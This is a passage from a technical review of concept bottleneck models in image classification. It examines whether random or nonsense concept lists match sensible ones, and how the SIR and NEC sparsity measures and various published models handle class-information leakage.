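They then compared random phrases with the same number of sensible concepts, using 60 for CIFAR-10, one per class for ImageNet, and two per class for the other datasets. The sensible concepts in the table come from LaBo's published lists. UCF-101 consists of still frames from videos of 101 human actions, and TinyImageNet contains small versions of images from 200 ImageNet classes. None of these models had a sparsity penalty.

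| Dataset | Concepts | Random phrases | LaBo concepts | Linear probe | LaBo's lead, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.20% | 90.93% | 94.59% | 1.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.50% | 70.98% | 77.53% | 2.48 |
| UCF-101 | 202 | 79.15% | 84.62% | 95.00% | 5.47 |
| CUB | 400 | 52.23% | 65.13% | 71.68% | 12.90 |
| TinyImageNet | 400 | 68.78% | 69.86% | 75.25% | 1.08 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 72.82% | 72.86% | 73.03% | 0.04 |

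Each accuracy is the mean of three runs. On the first five datasets, the standard deviation for random phrases ranged from 0.7 to 2.0 points. LaBo's lead on TinyImageNet is therefore not much larger than the variation between runs, while its lead on CUB is more than six times as large. Wang and Paschke also tested concepts from ConceptNet, the source that Post-hoc CBM uses. These concepts beat random phrases by 1.95 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 points on CIFAR-100.

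On ImageNet, random phrases, LaBo concepts and ConceptNet concepts all came within 0.25 points of the linear probe, as the previous section's algebra predicts for 1,000 texts and 512 features. The rows with fewer than 512 concepts better show whether the choice of words matters.

### Semantic Improvement over Random Concepts

Wang and Paschke summarise such comparisons in a measure called Semantic Improvement over Random Concepts (SIR). It is the relative gain in accuracy from replacing random concepts with sensible ones under the same budget:

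SIR = (A_sensible − A_random) / A_random × 100%

For LaBo, this is (65.13 − 52.23) / 52.23 = 24.7% on CUB and 1.9% on CIFAR-10. They interpret a high value as strong reliance on task-relevant features, and a value near zero as a sign of possible leakage.

A model can also get a high SIR by doing badly with random phrases. Besides flat models such as LaBo, Wang and Paschke tested a hierarchical model, which spreads its concepts over the nodes of a decision tree. On CIFAR-10 it reached 91.59% with sensible concepts, only 0.66 points above LaBo, but its SIR was 19.8%, ten times LaBo's. Almost all of the difference comes from the hierarchical model's lower accuracy with random phrases, 76.46%. If LaBo had also scored 76.46% with random phrases, its SIR would have been 18.9%, even with no change in how it used sensible concepts.

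Wang and Paschke designed the hierarchy to resist random concepts, so for them its low accuracy with random phrases is a success. The result suggests that the hierarchical model is less able to exploit irrelevant text. But the tree has four nodes, so each gets about 15 of the 60 phrases, and even the flat model reached only 72.02% with 16 random phrases. Having so few phrases per node could explain much of the hierarchical model's poor accuracy. This accuracy also comes from a separately trained model, so it can't show how the model with sensible concepts reaches its decisions.

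SIR is also hard to compare between datasets because the possible gain differs. If sensible concepts matched the linear probe exactly, a flat model's SIR would be 37.2% on CUB but only 0.3% on ImageNet. A value near zero on ImageNet would therefore not indicate how much the model relies on meaning.

### Related experiments and partial replications

Wang and Paschke cite *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), along with Yan and colleagues, for the finding that random concepts can preserve accuracy. In the main text, Shang and colleagues recommend using fewer than d concepts, for the mathematical reason given in the previous section, but report no experiment with random words. They did add freely trained vectors to LF-CBM's concepts on CIFAR-10, and accuracy rose until there were about 15 of these vectors. The vectors had no text attached, so the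 gain came from information that the named concepts had not supplied in a usable form.

In 2026, Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced learned concept projections with random numbers and obtained competitive accuracy, which supports the general finding. Random numbers are a stricter control than dictionary words because words have meanings of their own. For example, CLIP might score "harbour" higher on photographs of gulls because gulls and harbours often appear together.

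Nonsense names can also carry class information through the labelling process. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava et al., 2024) introduced a model that gets its concept labels from an object detector, which looks in each training image only for the concepts assigned to that image's class. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) describes a test that replaced the concept names with phrases such as "bird pizza" but kept their assignment to classes. The model could still make correct predictions from one or two of these phrases. If the detector reports "bird pizza" in some images of one species and never looks for it in images of other species, the label identifies the species. In the experiments with CLIP similarities, by contrast, every text gets a score on every image, and the classifier usually needs many random words.

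Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, found a similar result in zero-shot classification, where CLIP picks the class whose text best matches the image, without a trained final layer. Earlier work had added GPT-3 descriptions to the class names, as in "a photo of a waffle, which has a round shape", and averaged the similarities over several descriptions. Roth and colleagues replaced the descriptions with random words and strings of characters. Across eight datasets, ViT-B/32 averaged 57.34% with class names alone, 58.56% with GPT-3 descriptions and 58.57% with random text. The class name stays in every prompt, and averaging over many versions of a prompt may simply give a steadier embedding of that name, so this result isn't evidence of leakage in a CBM. The content of the descriptions did have some effect. Swapping whole lists of descriptions between classes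 lowered the average to 55.03%, and GPT-3 descriptions changed more of CLIP's predictions than random text did, even on datasets where random text was more accurate.

### What equal accuracy proves

If random phrases give 89.20% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and sensible concepts give 90.93%, at most the 1.73-point difference could be evidence that the model uses the concepts' meaning.

A model with sensible concepts may still rely on their meaning even if random words give the same accuracy. Suppose a model has to tell cats from trucks and its only concept is "wheels". If CLIP detects wheels reliably, the model classifies every image correctly and does so for the stated reason. A second model with 60 random phrases might also classify every image correctly, by combining many small differences in their scores. Retraining gives each list of concepts its own final layer, and the two layers can reach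 the same predictions in different ways.

Swapping in random words without retraining wouldn't show whether the original model had relied on the presence of wheels or on some irrelevant pattern in the scores for "wheels". The old weights fit the old text embeddings, so replacing those embeddings with random ones would probably lower accuracy in either case.

Accuracy tests can't reveal a wrong concept name either. If someone swapped the labels "a red head" and "webbed feet" in the finished model but left the text embeddings and weights in place, the explanations would be wrong but every prediction would stay the same.

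### Why sensible concepts did better on CUB

LaBo's 12.90-point lead on CUB suggests that the meaning of the concepts can matter when classes are hard to tell apart. Phrases about plumage and beaks plausibly align with the differences between species more often than random phrases do. Several other differences between the two lists and their training could also have contributed to the lead.

LaBo chooses concepts that discriminate between classes, while Wang and Paschke drew their random phrases blindly. Selection can matter a lot. With the same pool of sensible concepts, Wang and Paschke's hierarchical model scored between 52.08% and 65.79% on CUB depending on the selection method, a range wider than LaBo's lead. Even when picked at random, sensible concepts gave 57.54%, about ten points more than the 47.08% the model reached with random phrases. This comparison is approximate because the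 two figures come from separate experiments, but it suggests that the content of the texts helped even without careful selection. A cleaner test would apply LaBo's selection method to a large pool of random phrases.

The number of training images may matter too. After the validation split, Wang and Paschke had about 24 training images per class on CUB and 76 on UCF-101, the two datasets with the largest leads. They had 400 per class on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and 4,000 on CIFAR-10. With few examples, it may be harder for a final layer to learn which combinations of random scores distinguish two species, and relevant texts could make this easier. LaBo's large lead over the linear probe with one image per class fits this explanation. But CUB also has the most similar classes, so these results can't separate the two causes.

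The size of the lead is hard to reconcile with the earlier result on the same dataset and backbone. Yan and colleagues found that random words matched GPT-3 attributes at 512 texts and lost little at 256, but Wang and Paschke's random phrases were far behind at 400. Training length may be one reason. Yan and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 passes through the data, while Wang and Paschke allowed 200 and stopped after five passes without enough improvement. A final layer that must magnify small differences between scores may need the longer training. The word lists and data splits also differed, and neither group isolated the cause.

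In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the attributes that human annotators had marked in each image, and the best reached 37.5% accuracy. Yan and colleagues obtained 47.38% from 312 such attributes. Wang and Paschke's random phrases scored higher than both, at 52.23%, so accuracy at this level doesn't require any information about the named attributes. The human labels are noisy, since a single online worker annotated each image, and they record only presence or absence. A model that uses its concepts properly could pick up visual detail that the labels miss, so Saralajew and colleagues don't treat 37.5% as a strict limit for such a model.

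Relevant texts could also raise accuracy without measuring the features they name. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared CLIP scores for images with and without a concept and reported failure rates of 40–50%, with CLIP often scoring images without the concept higher. If CLIP associates the words "a red head" with certain woodpeckers, the score may rise on photographs of those species even when the head is out of view. The text's meaning would then help identify the species, but a user still couldn't tell from the score whether the bird in the photograph has a red head.

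## Experiments that swap in nonsense concepts where a projection layer is trained

CLIP can score any text, but a trained-projection model has to learn those scores from the features of a separate backbone, and it might fail to learn the scores of gibberish. Tapli and colleagues tested this with Roman law terms and random letter strings. A linear projection layer stayed accurate with both lists. Accuracy fell sharply when they added a non-linear function to the layer, but this may reflect how well that layer trained rather than any dependence on the concepts' meaning.

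### Roman law terms and random letter strings

The main dataset was ImageNet100, which contains 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The backbone was a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features. The concept scores came from SAIL, a vision-language model that embeds images and texts in a shared space, as CLIP does. Tapli and colleagues computed the similarity between each image and each concept, rescaled the similarities by their mean and standard deviation on the training data, and trained the projection layer to reproduce them with the smallest mean squared error. They used three lists:

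- 4,751 sensible concepts that GPT-3 had generated from the class names
- nouns, adjectives and verbs from the Wikipedia page on Roman law, with near-duplicates removed
- 2,500 strings of 5 to 14 random lower-case letters, such as "qkfns" and "gsankm"

The letter strings, which Tapli and colleagues call "random words", are a stricter control than the Roman law list, because that list includes "military" and "emperors", which a vision-language model could plausibly associate with some photographs.

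With either nonsense list, the linear model was more than 85% accurate. A linear model with GPT-3 concepts reached 87.96%, and a linear probe on the ResNet-50 features reached 91.30%. If Tapli and colleagues trained the linear models the same way, replacing every concept with nonsense lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points.

This result is expected because 2,500 strings outnumber the 2,048 features, so the stacked linear layers can reproduce any linear probe on those features. A few hundred strings would have been a harder test, since a layer that small can't reproduce every linear probe. The backbone probably helped too. If it was trained on ImageNet, as is usual for a ResNet-50, its features separated these 100 classes well even without the projection layer.

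### A ReLU inside the concept encoder

Tapli and colleagues' remedy replaces the projection layer with a small network, which they call a concept encoder. It has two linear layers with a ReLU between them, a function that changes negative numbers to 0 and leaves the rest alone. For backbone features z, the predicted concept activations are

ĉ = W₂ ReLU(W₁z + b₁) + b₂.

The final layer that turns ĉ into class scores is still linear. The linear model in this comparison has the same encoder without the ReLU. Tapli and colleagues put the non-linearity inside the encoder in their method section, but in their abstract they put it between the concept activations and the classifier, which would be a different model.

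Changing the concepts had little effect on the linear model. In the model with a ReLU, replacing the GPT-3 concepts with random strings lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points and also lowered it on Places365. Over ten runs with different random initializations, the ReLU models with nonsense concepts varied more than the others.

Tapli and colleagues conclude that the ReLU forces predictions to pass through the concepts, but even with the ReLU, the activations for random strings carried a great deal of class information. Replacing sensible concepts with random strings lowered the ReLU model's accuracy by 25 points, from about 85% to around 60%. Guessing among the 100 classes would give 1%.

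The ReLU also lowers accuracy when the concepts are sensible. Tapli and colleagues report the following accuracies on ImageNet100, where the linear probe reached 91.30%:

| Concept encoder | Without distillation | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 87.96% | 90.37% |
| With ReLU | 82.27% | 85.56% |

The main text gives 85.47% for the last entry. On Places365, the ReLU model reached 33.64% without distillation and 35.44% with it, far below the linear probe's 47.33%. LF-CBM, which also used a ResNet-50 but took its targets from CLIP, reached 43.68% on that dataset.

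### Distillation from a linear probe

Distillation trains one model to imitate another, called the teacher. Here the teacher is the linear probe. The final layer learns from both the correct labels and the probabilities that the teacher gives to every class.

A setting called the temperature makes the teacher's probabilities less extreme. Suppose the teacher scores an image 6 for "robin", 4 for "finch" and 0 for "pedestal". Converted directly, these scores become probabilities of 88%, 12% and 0.2%. Tapli and colleagues used a temperature of 2 for ImageNet100, which halves the scores before conversion and gives probabilities of 71%, 26% and 4%. The final layer therefore learns that this robin looks somewhat like a finch, which it couldn't learn from the label alone.

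Only the final layer trains on the distillation signal, so distillation can't add information to the concept activations, but it can help the final layer use more of the information already in them. The teacher is a probe that classifies directly from the backbone features, without concepts, so training rewards the final layer for copying a classifier that ignores them. With a linear encoder, the final layer copied the probe well enough to come within one point of its accuracy.

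This affects the nonsense experiment, because Tapli and colleagues state in their supplement that the ReLU model they used there was the distilled one. The model therefore reached its remaining 60% accuracy with a teacher's help. They don't report a ReLU model's accuracy with nonsense concepts and no teacher, so the size of the drop without distillation is unknown.

The concepts that contribute most to the distilled models' predictions look relevant, but Tapli and colleagues say that future work must determine whether the models also leak label information by encoding it outside the declared concepts.

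### Why an encoder that fits its targets would still leak

The encoder could still let class information through, even though the ReLU stops W₁ and the final layer from multiplying into a single matrix. Tapli and colleagues did not test the argument below, which is a deduction from the training objective.

Let v be SAIL's embedding of an image, a vector of m numbers, and let T be the matrix whose rows are the text embeddings of the concepts. Apart from the rescaling, which the final layer can absorb, the training targets are Tv, which is linear in v regardless of the network trained to predict it.

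If the encoder learned its targets perfectly, the final layer would receive Tv. If T also had rank m, the final layer could recover v and classify images as well as a linear probe on SAIL's own embedding, whether the concepts came from GPT-3 or were random letters. The model would in effect be a direct-similarity model with SAIL in place of CLIP, and Yan and colleagues found that 512 random words matched GPT-3 attributes in a model of that kind.

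A real encoder can't be perfect, because ResNet-50 features don't determine SAIL's embedding exactly. The conclusion survives this. Under mean squared error, the best prediction for an image is the average target over all images with the same features z. Because the targets are linear in v, that average is

E[Tv | z] = T E[v | z].

The best possible encoder therefore outputs T multiplied by E[v | z], the best estimate of SAIL's embedding. This estimate depends on the backbone and on SAIL, but not on the concepts. If a concept list gives T rank m, the final layer can undo T and use the estimate directly, so all such lists allow the same accuracy. The best linear encoder has the same form, with a linear estimate in place of E[v | z].

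A network with a ReLU can represent this solution. For example, if a feature z is 0.3 for one image and −0.2 for another, a hidden unit that computes ReLU(z) outputs 0.3 and 0, and a second that computes ReLU(−z) outputs 0 and 0.2. Subtracting the second from the first recovers 0.3 and −0.2. With 4,096 hidden units, the encoder could pass on all 2,048 features this way and so reproduce any linear projection layer. Fewer units would probably be enough, since a ResNet-50's pooled features are averages of ReLU outputs and are therefore never negative.

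The linearity problem reappears one layer later, because the encoder's second matrix, W₂, and the final layer, W_F, multiply into one matrix, W_F W₂, which acts on the hidden units. If there are at least as many concepts as hidden units and W₂ has full rank, the final layer can build any linear classifier on those hidden units. The concepts can then affect accuracy only through what the hidden units learned during training.

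Schmalwasser and colleagues prove a related result about random projections. Even after an invertible non-linear function, such as tanh, acts on the concept activations, a classifier that first reverses the function can recover the backbone features exactly. The proof doesn't cover Tapli and colleagues' model, because ReLU isn't invertible and the model's final layer is linear, but it shows that adding a non-linearity doesn't necessarily remove information.

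### What could explain the 25-point drop

If the best encoder allows the same accuracy with any sufficiently varied concept list, the encoders in the experiment were probably not close to the best. Any explanation also has to account for why the linear model kept its accuracy with the same backbone and targets.

The number of hidden units, which Tapli and colleagues don't report, may be part of the explanation. An encoder with too few units has to discard some information, and training keeps whatever helps predict the targets. Scores for GPT-3 concepts such as "a bright orange breast" probably differ a lot between classes, so hidden units that predict them would also separate the classes. Scores for "qkfns" may depend more on properties that vary within a class, such as lighting or background. The linear encoder's results show that a linear layer had enough units, but a ReLU layer may need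 more because each of its units outputs 0 for some images.

Training difficulties are another possible explanation, since accuracy depended noticeably on the random starting values. If the nonsense scores simply contained too little class information, all ten runs should have reached a similar limit. One known cause of such variation is a ReLU unit whose input becomes negative for every training image, so that it outputs only 0 and stops learning.

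The results with sensible concepts also suggest that the encoder loses information for reasons unrelated to the words. A ReLU encoder with enough hidden units can do everything a linear one can, yet without distillation it was 5.69 points less accurate with GPT-3 concepts. Even if those points were leakage that the ReLU removed, a closer fit to SAIL's scores can't be what removed it, because an encoder with a closer fit would pass on more of SAIL's embedding.

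The GPT-3 list was also longer, with 4,751 concepts compared with 2,500 strings. This does not affect the rank of a linear layer with 2,048 inputs. However, if the ReLU encoder had more than 2,500 units in its hidden layer, the final layer could have had access to all the hidden units with the GPT-3 list but not with the strings.

Training the final layer directly on SAIL's actual similarities for the 2,500 strings, with no encoder in between, would take little compute and help decide between these explanations. High accuracy would mean that the encoder lost class information contained in the scores. Low accuracy would mean that SAIL's scores for nonsense are poor evidence about the class, which would support Tapli and colleagues' reading. It would also help to repeat the original test with wider encoders and lists of equal length, and to report how closely each encoder matched its targets.

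Until someone runs such tests, the drop in accuracy is better evidence about the concept list than about the finished model. A large drop can indicate that the list suits the images badly. High accuracy with a sensible list doesn't show that the final layer relies on what the concepts mean, because the encoder can pass on the rest of SAIL's embedding along with the concepts.

### Nonsense concepts in LF-CBM itself

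No one appears to have published a test that trains LF-CBM on nonsense concepts, or that trains any other projection layer to reproduce CLIP's scores for them. Tapli and colleagues present their linear model as an example of LF-CBM's weakness, but the two models differ in several ways:

| | LF-CBM | Linear model in the nonsense test |
|---|---|---|
| Source of targets | CLIP | SAIL |
| Training objective | cos cubed | mean squared error |
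| Concept encoder | one linear layer | two linear layers |
| Concept filters | five | none described for the letter strings |

The algebra also applies to LF-CBM, because its layers are linear. In practice, LF-CBM's filters for absent and poorly matched concepts could change the outcome. If they removed most of the random strings, too few might remain to preserve the backbone's features.

Irrelevant concepts can pass the filter for absent concepts, as "a bed" did in Oikarinen and colleagues' run on CIFAR-10. When they trained the same model with no filters, the final layer gave "a bed" a small positive weight for the class "automobile".

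LF-CBM can also fail with an unsuitable concept list. When Oikarinen and colleagues took their concepts from ConceptNet instead of GPT-3, accuracy on CUB fell from 74.31% to 2.19%, while on the other four datasets it fell by at most 1.51 points. They explain that ConceptNet lacks concepts for names as specific as "Groove billed Ani". They don't report how many concepts remained, but a very short list would explain the failure, since the choice of concepts stops affecting a linear model's accuracy only when there are enough of them.

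Results might also differ between CLIP and SAIL targets. With sensible concepts and a ResNet-50 backbone, Tapli and colleagues' full method reached 89.16% accuracy on ImageNet100 with CLIP and 85.56% with SAIL, so the encoder lost less accuracy when CLIP supplied the targets. Their entropy score for concept lists clearly separates GPT-3 concepts from Roman law terms with SAIL but barely separates them with CLIP. Both results make it doubtful that nonsense concepts would lower a ReLU model's accuracy by 25 points with CLIP.

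The closest independent evidence on LF-CBM comes from Schmalwasser and colleagues, who found that untrained random layers were nearly as accurate as LF-CBM models of the same size. They also trained LF-CBM on Elements, a synthetic dataset of objects such as "red striped square", where each image's true concepts are known. With CLIP's scores as targets, the concept activations matched the true labels only 56% of the time. The trained final layer still used these activations to classify 99% of images correctly among 36 classes, whereas a fixed rule that maps true concepts to classes got 54% right from the same activations.

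That experiment used sensible concept names, so it doesn't test what happens when nonsense concepts replace them. The setting also favoured leakage, because the backbone had been trained to recognise these objects and CLIP may be unusually poor at scoring plain shapes on a white background. Even so, a projection layer trained on CLIP's scores measured the named concepts badly but passed on nearly all the information needed to identify the class.

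## Accuracy under a limit on the number of concepts per decision

Nonsense concepts can match the accuracy of a linear probe when the final layer can combine hundreds or thousands of their scores. If it can combine only a few, nonsense concepts should lose most of their predictive value, while meaningful ones should keep more. Researchers have tested this by shortening the concept list for the whole dataset and by limiting how many concepts each class may use. Both limits usually make nonsense concepts much less accurate. They are less effective against a trained projection layer, which can put so much class information into a single score that one or two concepts per class are enough for accurate classification.

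### One short list for the whole dataset

Yan and colleagues designed LM4CV to find a short list among thousands of GPT-3 attributes. The method has four steps:

1. Train K vectors in CLIP's embedding space, together with a classifier, to predict the images' classes.
2. During this training, penalise vectors that stray from the attributes' text embeddings. The penalty is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as larger if it lies in a direction in which the text embeddings vary little.
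3. For each vector in turn, pick the attribute whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to it, skipping attributes already on the list.
4. Discard the vectors and train a new linear classifier on the images' CLIP similarities to the K chosen attributes.

The table compares the method's accuracy on CUB with that of attributes that people had designed for the dataset, also scored by CLIP.

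| Attributes in the list | LM4CV | Human-designed attributes, CLIP scores |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31.67% | 12.64% |
| 16 | 48.55% | 26.41% |
| 32 | 60.27% | 28.69% |
| 312 | 65.17% | 52.60% |

Even with a short list, the attributes' meanings may not matter. The first step trains vectors to separate the species before any words are attached, and the third step attaches the nearest available text to each vector.

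Results with the human-designed attributes also weakly suggest leakage. A classifier using 32 of them reached 28.69% accuracy with CLIP's scores but only 9.78% with human annotators' labels, weighted by the annotators' confidence. Noise in the human labels may explain part of the gap, but CLIP's scores also vary with everything else in the photograph, and a classifier can use that variation.

LM4CV's final layer is dense, so every species has a weight for each of the 32 attributes. An explanation for one woodpecker therefore has 32 contributions, including some from attributes that GPT-3 wrote for gulls or hummingbirds. Limiting each species to five concepts means cutting the whole list to five, which all 200 species then have to share.

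### The number of effective concepts

Srivastava and colleagues proposed the number of effective concepts (NEC) to measure short lists and sparse final layers on one scale. NEC is the average number of non-zero final-layer weights per class:

NEC(W_F) = (1/C) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[(W_F)ᵢⱼ ≠ 0]

Here i runs over the C classes and j over the k concepts, and the bracket counts 1 for each non-zero weight and 0 otherwise. Take a model with three classes and four concepts:

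| Class | "a red head" | "black wings" | "webbed feet" | "a streaked breast" | Non-zero weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| Duck | −1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Sparrow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |

The NEC is (3 + 2 + 1)/3 = 2. A dense final layer would have an NEC of 4, the length of the list. Published models can have a much higher NEC. Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, cite about 500 non-zero weights in Post-hoc CBM's final layer for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, or an NEC of about 50.

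To reach a chosen NEC, Srivastava and colleagues train the final layer at 50 strengths of the sparsity penalty λ. They start with the strongest, which leaves the fewest weights, and lower λ by about 12% at a time until it reaches 1/500 of its starting value. This series is called a regularisation path. They take the weight matrix from the path whose NEC is closest to the target and set its smallest weights to zero until the NEC equals the target. In the example above, pruning to an NEC of 1 would remove the three weights of size 1 and leave each bird with one concept.

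ANEC-5 is accuracy at an NEC of 5, chosen because a person can easily inspect five concepts. ANEC-avg is the mean accuracy at NEC 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30.

### VLG-CBM against an untrained random layer

Srivastava and colleagues used these measures to compare earlier models with their own Vision-Language-Guided CBM (VLG-CBM). In VLG-CBM, a language model first lists concepts for each class, as in LF-CBM. Grounding DINO, an object detector guided by text prompts, then searches the training images for these concepts and draws a box around each one it finds. A concept's label for an image is 1 if the detector finds the concept with a confidence above 0.15, and 0 otherwise. The projection layer learns to predict these labels, partly from crops around single boxes. The final layer is sparse and linear.

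The comparison also included an untrained random layer. Each cell gives ANEC-5 and then ANEC-avg, in per cent.

| Backbone | Dataset | Random layer | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 67.55 / 77.45 | 84.05 / 85.43 | 88.55 / 88.63 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 29.52 / 47.21 | 56.52 / 62.24 | 65.73 / 66.48 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 18.04 / 39.63 | 52.88 / 62.24 | 59.74 / 62.70 |
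| CLIP ResNet-50 | CUB | 25.37 / 40.13 | 31.35 / 52.70 | 60.38 / 66.03 |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | ImageNet | 41.49 / 61.97 | 60.30 / 67.92 | 73.15 / 73.98 |
| ResNet-18 trained on CUB | CUB | 68.91 / 73.44 | 53.51 / 69.11 | 75.79 / 75.82 |

Srivastava and colleagues conclude from the random layer's low ANEC-5 that an NEC of 5 controls leakage. The results with CLIP's backbone partly support this conclusion. The random layer is far less accurate than LF-CBM on three of the four datasets, but on ImageNet it is still about 180 times more accurate than guessing.

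The last row contradicts the conclusion. With a ResNet-18 already trained to classify the same 200 species, a random layer with meaningless concepts reached 68.91% accuracy at NEC 5. That is 15 points more than LF-CBM and about 90% of the standard network's 76.70%. Only VLG-CBM's margin over the random layer could therefore be evidence that its concepts matter, and that margin is 6.88 points with this backbone, compared with 35 points with CLIP's.

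The backbone's training probably explains most of this. A network trained to tell species apart gives similar features to photographs of the same species and different features to photographs of different species, so even a random weighted sum of those features differs between many species. The two ImageNet rows fit this explanation, since the random layer was more than twice as accurate with the backbone trained on ImageNet's own classes as with the other backbone. LF-CBM did worse than the random layer, possibly because its CUB list has only about 200 concepts, many with similar scores, while the random layer had 512 varied directions.

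A number of effective concepts (NEC) that suppresses leakage with one backbone can thus permit it with another, so each comparison needs a random baseline with the same backbone and NEC. The published averages imply that, with the ImageNet-trained backbone, mean accuracy over NEC 10 to 30 was 66.1% for the random layer and 69.4% for LF-CBM. The gap between them was 18.8 points at NEC 5 but averaged 3.4 points over this range. Srivastava and colleagues give no error bars, because repeating the experiments would have required too many resources, so small differences between methods are uncertain.

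LM4CV did worse than the random layer on all four datasets with the CLIP backbone. At NEC 5, its accuracy was 53.72% on CIFAR-10 and 3.63% on CUB. LM4CV had only five concepts in total at this setting, so all its class scores were combinations of the same five numbers, while a random layer with 512 concepts can use a different five for each species. Srivastava and colleagues show that LM4CV explained three different birds with the same five attributes, including a "broad tail that is shorter than other pelican species".

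Their figures for LM4CV may still be too low. They measured a mean accuracy of 15.25% on CUB with lists of 5 to 30 concepts, whereas Yan and colleagues had reported 31.67% with eight attributes and 48.55% with 16. The two groups used different versions of CLIP and may have trained their models differently.

### What five weights can carry

Even with a limit of five weights per class, a random layer allows many combinations of concepts. There are about 10¹⁶ ways to choose five concepts from the 4,096 in the ImageNet experiments, and each class can use a different set.

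Theorem 4.1 compares a probe's weight vector with the directions that the random concepts span, which allows a rough estimate of how much choosing the concepts helps. With CLIP ResNet-50's 1,024 features, five random directions fixed in advance capture 0.5% of the vector's squared length on average, while the five of 4,096 that align best with it capture about 6%. For CUB, with 512 random concepts, the best five capture about 4% with CLIP's 1,024 features and 8% with ResNet-18's 512, which may contribute to the high accuracy in the last row of the table. Even 8% is a small share, but it can be enough when the classes lie far apart.

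NEC also doesn't measure how much information passes through each weight. Five hard activations can form at most 2⁵ = 32 patterns, so a class score built from them can take at most 32 values. Soft activations have no such limit, and each can depend on all the backbone's features.

NEC is an average over classes, so it can hide large differences between them. On CUB, an NEC of 5 allows 1,000 non-zero weights in total, and a model could give 190 species three weights each and the ten hardest species 43 each. Srivastava and colleagues plotted the distribution for VLG-CBM on CUB and Places365 and found that most classes had around five weights and a small number had more. The model also picks the class with the highest score, so all 1,000 weights can affect a prediction, not only those of the predicted class.

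The most serious gap is that a trained projection layer can leak class information even at a low NEC. If the rows of W_c are the weights of a linear probe, with one row per class, the model has 200 "concepts" on CUB, each of which is the probe's score for one species. A final layer with a single weight of 1 per class then reproduces the probe exactly, so the NEC is 1 and the accuracy is the probe's, whatever the concepts are named. An untrained layer can't do this, because its rows don't depend on the classes. Its low accuracy at NEC 5 is therefore evidence only about untrained layers, and a trained layer at the same NEC may leak far more.

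### Class information in VLG-CBM's labels

VLG-CBM's training labels push its projection layer towards this extreme case. The detector searches each image only for the concepts of that image's true class, so every other concept is labeled 0 without a search.

Suppose "a red head" is on the list for only one species, a woodpecker, and a red head is visible in 90% of that woodpecker's photographs and 10% of photographs of the other 199 species. If all species are equally common, seeing a red head raises the probability of this woodpecker from 0.5% to about 4%. A label of 1 for "a red head" raises it to 100%, because the detector never checked other species for red heads. To fit such labels, the projection layer must give red-headed finches a low score for "a red head", so it becomes closer to a detector for the woodpecker than a detector for red heads.

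The detector's errors can bring the concept labels even closer to class labels. When Srivastava and colleagues checked the detector against CUB's human annotations, it found 97% of the concepts that were present, but 28% of its detections were wrong. A detector that often reports the concepts named in its prompt will mark a class's concepts as present in most of that class's images, including some that don't show them.

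The "bird pizza" test in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* shows how much this matters. Antonio De Santis and colleagues ran it on CUB with VLG-CBM's published code. They replaced the concepts' names with random phrases but kept the concepts' assignment to classes. Every phrase began with "bird" so that the detector would find something in at least some images. They measured sparsity as the number of concepts that account for 95% of a class score.

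With an average of about 1.5 concepts per class score, VLG-CBM was almost as accurate as the network without concepts, whether the concept names were real or random. An NEC of 5 would not have exposed the problem, since the model needed fewer than two concepts per class score on average.

In the next test, the detector searched every image for every concept. Accuracy fell substantially with both real and random names, and it now rose as the model used more concepts. Real names did slightly better than random ones when the limit was tight. With real names and five concepts per score, this class-agnostic version of VLG-CBM reached 69.12%, compared with 58.08% for LF-CBM. The lead was thus about 11 points, half of the 22 points in the original comparison at NEC 5.

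The 69.12% is also almost the same as the 68.91% that Srivastava and colleagues got on the same dataset from an untrained random layer with a ResNet-18. The comparison is approximate because the studies counted concepts differently, but it suggests that without the class information in its labels, VLG-CBM does about as well on CUB as a random layer.

Part of the drop may come from worse labels. Searching every image for hundreds of concepts gives the detector many more chances to detect something that isn't there. On test images, the class-agnostic model ranked images with a concept above images without it only 62% of the time, judged by the detector's own labels, where guessing would give 50%. The fall in accuracy with real names therefore reflects both the removal of class information and the added noise. The result with random names under the original labelling doesn't have this problem,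 because a name like "bird pizza" has no correct labels to begin with.

De Santis and colleagues also built a model, M-CBM, that draws on all classes for its labels. It first trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the backbone's features as a set of units, only a few of which are active for each image. GPT-4.1 then names each unit from example images and marks whether each of about 1,000 images, chosen from across the classes, contains the named concept. On CUB, M-CBM reached 72.54% at NEC 5, about four points above the untrained random layer. Its average over NEC 5 to 30 was 73.70%, compared with 73.44% for the random layer, so the advantage nearly disappears with looser limits. Similarly, in their own test, M-CBM's real names gave higher accuracy than random names with three to five concepts per score, but from about ten upwards the two were similarly accurate.

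Another of their experiments shows that accuracy on CUB depends little on concept quality. They replaced GPT-4.1 with an open-source model that gave vaguer names and poorer labels. M-CBM's rate of correctly ranking images by concept fell from 90% to 74%, but accuracy with five concepts per score fell only from 73.70% to 71.40%. On ImageNet, the same change lowered accuracy from 72.18% to 56.76%. They suggest that CUB may be more prone to leakage because separating its classes takes less information.

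### How later work uses, amends or replaces NEC

Some researchers use NEC mainly to make comparisons fair. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) sets NEC near 30 for every model except the dense standard one, which gives the methods similar sparsity. At that level, however, a random layer can perform almost as well as a trained one, as it did on ImageNet. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* compares an NEC of 5 with the use of all activations and finds that the top two concepts dominate the decision in both cases. This concentration makes explanations short but doesn't rule out leakage, since VLG-CBM with random names also needed only one or two concepts.

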